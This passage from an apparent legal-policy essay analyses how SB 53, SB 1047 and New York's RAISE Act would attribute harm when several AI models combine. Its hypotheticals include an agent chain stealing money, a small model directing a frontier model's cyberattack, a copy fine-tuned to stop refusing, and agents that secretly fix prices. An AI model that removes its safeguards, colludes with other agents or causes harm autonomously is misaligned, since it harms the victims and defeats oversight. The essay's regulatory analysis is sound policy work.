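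A judge could reasonably consider the agents' actions together, rely on the intent of the criminal who designed the chain, and find that the last agent took the money. But if that agent ran on a small model, no frontier model took the money. The two older texts would have avoided that problem because they covered crimes by any AI model. Under SB 1047, each company could still have tried to use the combination exclusion by arguing that its model added little to what the other models could do.

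The theft would also have fallen outside SB 53 if the criminal had stayed awake and approved each step. He supervised nothing after midnight, but the five companies could still argue that designing all twenty steps was itself a meaningful intervention.

A company assessing this risk alone would probably underestimate it. Suppose older agents complete each of the 20 steps correctly 90 percent of the time, newer ones do so 99 percent of the time, and one failure stops the theft. The chain then succeeds 12 percent of the time with the older agents (0.9^20) and 82 percent with the newer ones (0.99^20). If Alder upgrades only its own four agents, the chance of success rises from 12 to 18 percent. Each of the five companies could honestly measure a gain of about 5.6 points from its own upgrade. Those gains total 28 points, but the five upgrades together add 70.

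### A small model in charge of a frontier model

An extortionist sets up a small model, trained with a hundredth of the state laws' computing threshold for a frontier model, and leaves it to run by itself. The small model opens an account with Alder and instructs an agent running on Alder's frontier model to lock a shipping line's computers. Refrigerated cargo worth $1.2 billion spoils.

SB 53 clearly covers this case because a frontier model conducted a cyberattack. It makes no difference that the small model watched and approved every step, since only *human* oversight takes an attack outside the definition. The harm is therefore attributed to Alder's model. The small model's maker has no duty to assess anything beforehand or to report afterwards, although it may send the state a report, as any member of the public can. Alder must report the attack but may know only that a paying customer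 asked for unusual work on a network, because the instructions that reveal the purpose are on the extortionist's computer.

If Alder's model had instead written the attack plan and the small model had carried it out, the loss would not count under SB 53 unless Alder's model had evaded someone's control. It could still have counted under the two older texts, though in New York Alder could have argued that the extortionist, a human actor, inflicted the loss.

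In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) credit the California and New York laws with basing their heavier duties on characteristics of the developer instead of the technical product alone. They argue that this avoids some difficulties in classifying products but may miss capable agents from smaller companies. The shipping line's loss shows a narrower version of the problem. The law covers the attack only because the small model passed the work to a large one.

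### A stranger's copy

Alder publishes its model's weights. A stranger pays to have Birch's model write ten thousand sample answers, uses them to train a copy of Alder's model not to refuse requests, for $1,000, and leaves the copy running with an instruction to make money. The copy breaks into an exchange and takes digital assets worth $1.2 billion.

Under SB 53, the copy is still a frontier model, and it committed a theft without supervision. Alder has to assess that risk because it published the weights. Birch also contributed materially if the sample answers taught the copy how exchanges protect their assets. If they only taught it to stop refusing, Birch's contribution is hard to call material, because anybody could have written those answers. The stranger has no duty to assess or report anything.

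SB 1047 would probably have reached the same result, although its drafting error about cheap fine-tuning would have required the Attorney General to trace the loss to the original model. Under the 2025 New York text, the three conditions would have applied only if the stranger rather than the copy inflicted the loss.

SB 53 requires Alder to report incidents pertaining to "its" frontier models, but the act doesn't specify whether a stranger's altered copy is still Alder's. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report incidents affecting derivatives only if it controlled them. SB 53 has no such limit, which suggests that the copy counts, but "its" could also mean the models that a company owns or runs. Even if the copy counts, Alder would have to learn of the incident before it could report it, and its best source might be the exchange's own announcement.

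### Harmless steps that add up

Six firms that make, store and deliver a refrigerated medicine use agents from four developers to manage their orders. One agent delays a delivery by a day to save fuel. Another responds by cutting its next order, and a third responds to the smaller order by moving its refrigerated trucks elsewhere. Every step is sensible and all the firms want the medicine to arrive, but after five weeks of such reactions, stock worth $1.2 billion has passed its expiry date.

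Hammond and colleagues call a failure among agents with the same goal "miscoordination" and list feedback loops among the ways such a failure can grow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the system as a whole behaves in a way that no single agent does.

This loss does not count under SB 53. No model attacked a computer, committed a listed crime or evaded anyone's control, so it doesn't matter whether five weeks of small changes are a "single incident". They probably aren't, although the firms' insurers might describe the expiry of the stock as one event. The result would be the same if the agents had secretly agreed to push up the price, since price-fixing is not a listed crime. The 2025 New York text had no single-incident requirement, but it too required a weapon or conduct that would be a crime.

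SB 1047 is the only text that might have covered the loss, because a long shortage of an important medicine could reasonably count among its other grave harms "to public safety and security". Each developer would then have argued that its model did little and that any other agent could have delayed a delivery without its help. Under current law, the loss is attributed to no one, and no developer has to assess or report it.

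### Results

| Case | SB 1047 | 2025 RAISE Act | SB 53's definition | Who must assess and report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned port | Probably counts, for both | Counts against a company only if the three conditions hold | Counts for both if either half was expert-level; otherwise a judge decides | Alder and Birch |
| Burned transformers | Counts for both, unless a judge applies the but-for test | Probably the same, if the gang's instruction was not meaningful intervention | Probably counts for both, with more doubt in Illinois | Alder and Birch |
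| Chain of twenty agents | Probably counts, though a company with minor steps may escape | Uncertain | Counts only if a judge finds that a frontier model committed the theft | All five companies if it counts, except any whose part was trivial |
| Locked shipping line | Counts, for Alder | Probably counts, for Alder | Counts, for Alder | Alder, but not the small model's maker |
| Stranger's copy | Probably counts, for Alder | Uncertain | Counts for Alder; for Birch only if its answers added a skill | Alder, though its duty to report depends on "its" |
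| Expired medicine | Possibly counts | Does not count | Does not count | Nobody |

SB 1047 and the 2025 New York act would also have required the companies to address beforehand, in their testing, what happens when someone combines their models with other software. SB 53's list of subjects that a framework must cover doesn't mention such combinations.

### Whether joint harm is anyone's to assess

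The table relies on a broad reading of SB 53, under which several companies can materially contribute to one disaster and each must take the shared result into account. The text gives this reading considerable support. To "contribute" is to supply part of something alongside others. The combination exclusion removes harm only if the model did *not* materially contribute, which implies that the definition covers harm from a combination if the model did. Deploying a model includes making it available for combination with other software, so the risks of that use are among those a developer creates. The rule that the singular includes the plural resolves much of the difficulty with "a frontier model". The risk must also be foreseeable, and it is, because researchers have found that people can combine models that were each judged safe to complete harmful tasks that none of the models would complete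 alone.

The narrower view starts from the duties instead of the definition. A large developer's framework has to describe how the company decides whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Its transparency report summarizes assessments of the risks "from the frontier model" that it is releasing, and its incident reports cover its own models. No provision gives Alder access to Birch's model before release, to Birch's test results or to the records of a customer who uses both. An Illinois auditor will check Alder's compliance and then, perhaps under a separate contract, Birch's, without having to examine what happens when a customer connects the two models. On this view, the act requires each company to assess only its own product, and no one has to assess the combination.

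Companies have a fair argument for the narrower view. Alder can't test its model with one that Birch will release next spring, and it would be odd to penalize Alder for failing to predict that model. A law that makes every developer responsible for anticipating every other developer's products could also produce pages of useless speculation.

Still, the two views conflict less than they seem to, because the definition determines which harms matter and the duties determine how much work the company must do. The broad view of the definition is more convincing, since a company that leaves out every joint harm leaves out risks to which its model would materially contribute. A developer doesn't need a copy of every other model to consider how its own might add to an attack that uses several. It can, for example, give testers whatever rival models are on the market, much as Hong and colleagues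 let their participants switch between three companies' models.

The narrower view better predicts what companies will do. SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds, and Alder breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework, but not if the framework overlooks Birch. If five companies each set a threshold of 10 points and each find a gain of 6, all of them can publish accurate reports that find no serious risk. The misleading-statements rule is unlikely to cover these reports, since every statement about a single model would be true.

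The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness in its reporting rules. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their system or model. With agents, the harm may come from the interaction of a model, its tools and its settings, and different companies may hold the relevant information. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the result or full responsibility for it. A state legislature that wants somebody to examine how the parts interacted will therefore not find a ready solution in Europe.

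### Putting "including other models" back

The simplest fix would be to restore these three words from SB 1047 to SB 53's combination exclusion, so that no one could argue that "software" does not cover AI models.

The words would be added to an exclusion and would widen it, so if they had any effect, they would clarify an excuse for developers rather than give them a duty. Because the exclusion adds almost nothing to the definition, none of the six results would change.

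The words would have more effect in the list of things that a framework must cover, as a requirement to assess the model in combination with other software, including other models. That would bring back something like the 2025 New York testing rule and settle the dispute in favor of the broad view. Developers would object that they can't test everything. Ten frontier models can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, not counting tools or smaller models. A legislature could answer by requiring tests only of the combinations that customers commonly use. But attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those, and a company could learn which combinations are common only by watching its customers closely.

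### Pooling the reports

In the poisoned port case, Alder may have a record of the chemistry and Birch a record of the wind. An official who received both records could combine them. In each state, all developers' reports already go to one office, but there are limits on where that office can send them. California and Illinois officials may pass incident reports to their legislature, their governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. New York's office has more freedom and may send them to other governmental entities. New York's statutory text (New York State Senate, 2026) also authorizes rules requiring further information after a critical safety incident. New York could therefore begin combining the reports it receives without a new statute.

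Developers would not see the pooled reports. The states' annual summaries must be anonymous and aggregated, so Birch could not learn from them that its conversation about wind was half of a larger incident. Letting rivals read one another's reports would solve that, but the reports describe weaknesses in each company's safeguards, and a file containing all of them would be a target for theft. Companies would also worry, with some reason, that regular exchanges among competitors would look like collusion.

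A more basic objection is that a pool contains only what companies report. Under SB 53, a company that knows about one harmless-looking half has nothing to report until the disaster happens, so the pool would help investigators afterward but would not warn anyone. For the pool to give a warning, the law would have to require companies to report attempts and suspicious patterns, and officials would have to find a few useful records among many thousands of useless ones. Neither rule would produce reports about the agents that let the medicine expire, because none of them did anything suspicious.

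### A clause on intervening AI actors

The three conditions in the 2025 New York text applied only to harm that people inflict. A clause on intervening AI actors could extend them to harm that AI systems inflict. In the shipping line case, the state would then have had to show that the small model's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and preventable consequence of releasing Alder's model.

This would make sense in a text that already protects developers from liability for what people do. SB 53 has no clause on human actors, so there it would excuse developers when another machine intervenes but not when a person does. It would also be easy to abuse in a long chain of agents. In the bank theft, the companies behind the first nineteen of the twenty agents could each have blamed a later agent, and the company behind the last could have said that its agent was only following the nineteenth.

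A legislature could write the opposite clause, that another AI system's conduct does not by itself end a developer's contribution to the harm. That fits SB 53 better and would help a judge used to thinking of superseding causes as people or natural events. Upstream developers would object that they might have to account for another company's carelessly built agent, which they did not choose and can't inspect. The objection is weaker while the definition governs only assessments and reports, since accounting for such an agent there just takes some work. It would be much stronger if a court applied the clause in a suit for damages.

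Some experimental evidence suggests that a clause would matter. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants preferred to assign cause and blame to a human rather than an AI, even when both made the same decision or took the same action. Legal judgments about causation often rest on common sense, so judges and juries may be quicker to treat an act as displacing the developer's as the cause of harm if a human did it than if a machine did. The study measured ordinary people's intuitions, not verdicts, and it doesn't show which actor should bear the blame.

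### Joint or proportionate responsibility

The remaining change concerns who pays, which the enacted definitions leave to tort law. A legislature could make every company that materially contributed jointly responsible for the whole loss, or make each responsible only for its share. If the five companies behind the bank theft had equal shares, each would owe $240 million under a proportionate rule, and if two of them were bankrupt, the bank would lose $480 million. Under a joint rule, the bank could collect the whole $1.2 billion from Alder, which would then have to pursue the others for $960 million.

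SB 1047 would have imposed joint and several liability only on affiliated companies that had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability goes further by extending joint and several liability to companies that developed the same model one after another, but it does not extend it to companies whose separate models were used together in a customer's system.

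A proportionate rule needs a way to measure each party's share. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes to measure a developer's liability by the system's profile at deployment, and a user's by what the user did in relation to that profile. This would help most in the case of the stranger's copy, where one person took a known product and changed it. It would help less in the case with five developers, because all their profiles would describe models that could translate a form. Market share would be no better a measure, because a company with half the market may have supplied the least important step. The experiments on failure attribution also suggest that experts would be unlikely to agree on the percentages.

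*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a precedent in corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity instead of dividing liability among its employees. Under that approach, the law would treat the twenty agents as one organization that is liable for the whole loss. The comparison is useful if one company runs all the agents, because that company can pay. It fits the bank theft badly because the agents have no assets, owners or address. The only person behind them is the criminal who connected them, and he has presumably disappeared.

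Critics object to joint responsibility because of the incentives it creates as well as its unfairness. Alder might have to pay for Birch's mistakes, and it could protect itself by refusing to let its model work with other companies' models. Large companies could do this, but smaller ones could not, because they depend on connecting their products to larger models. Supporters might answer that developers would instead test combinations of models and insure against the harm they cause, but nobody has enough experience of such losses to set a premium.

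Neither rule would help the firms that lost the medicine, because there is no liability to divide unless someone did something wrong or a legislature has imposed strict liability. The developers could all show that their agents behaved sensibly, and the firms themselves chose to connect the agents. The six firms, or their insurers, would most likely bear their own losses, which total $1.2 billion.
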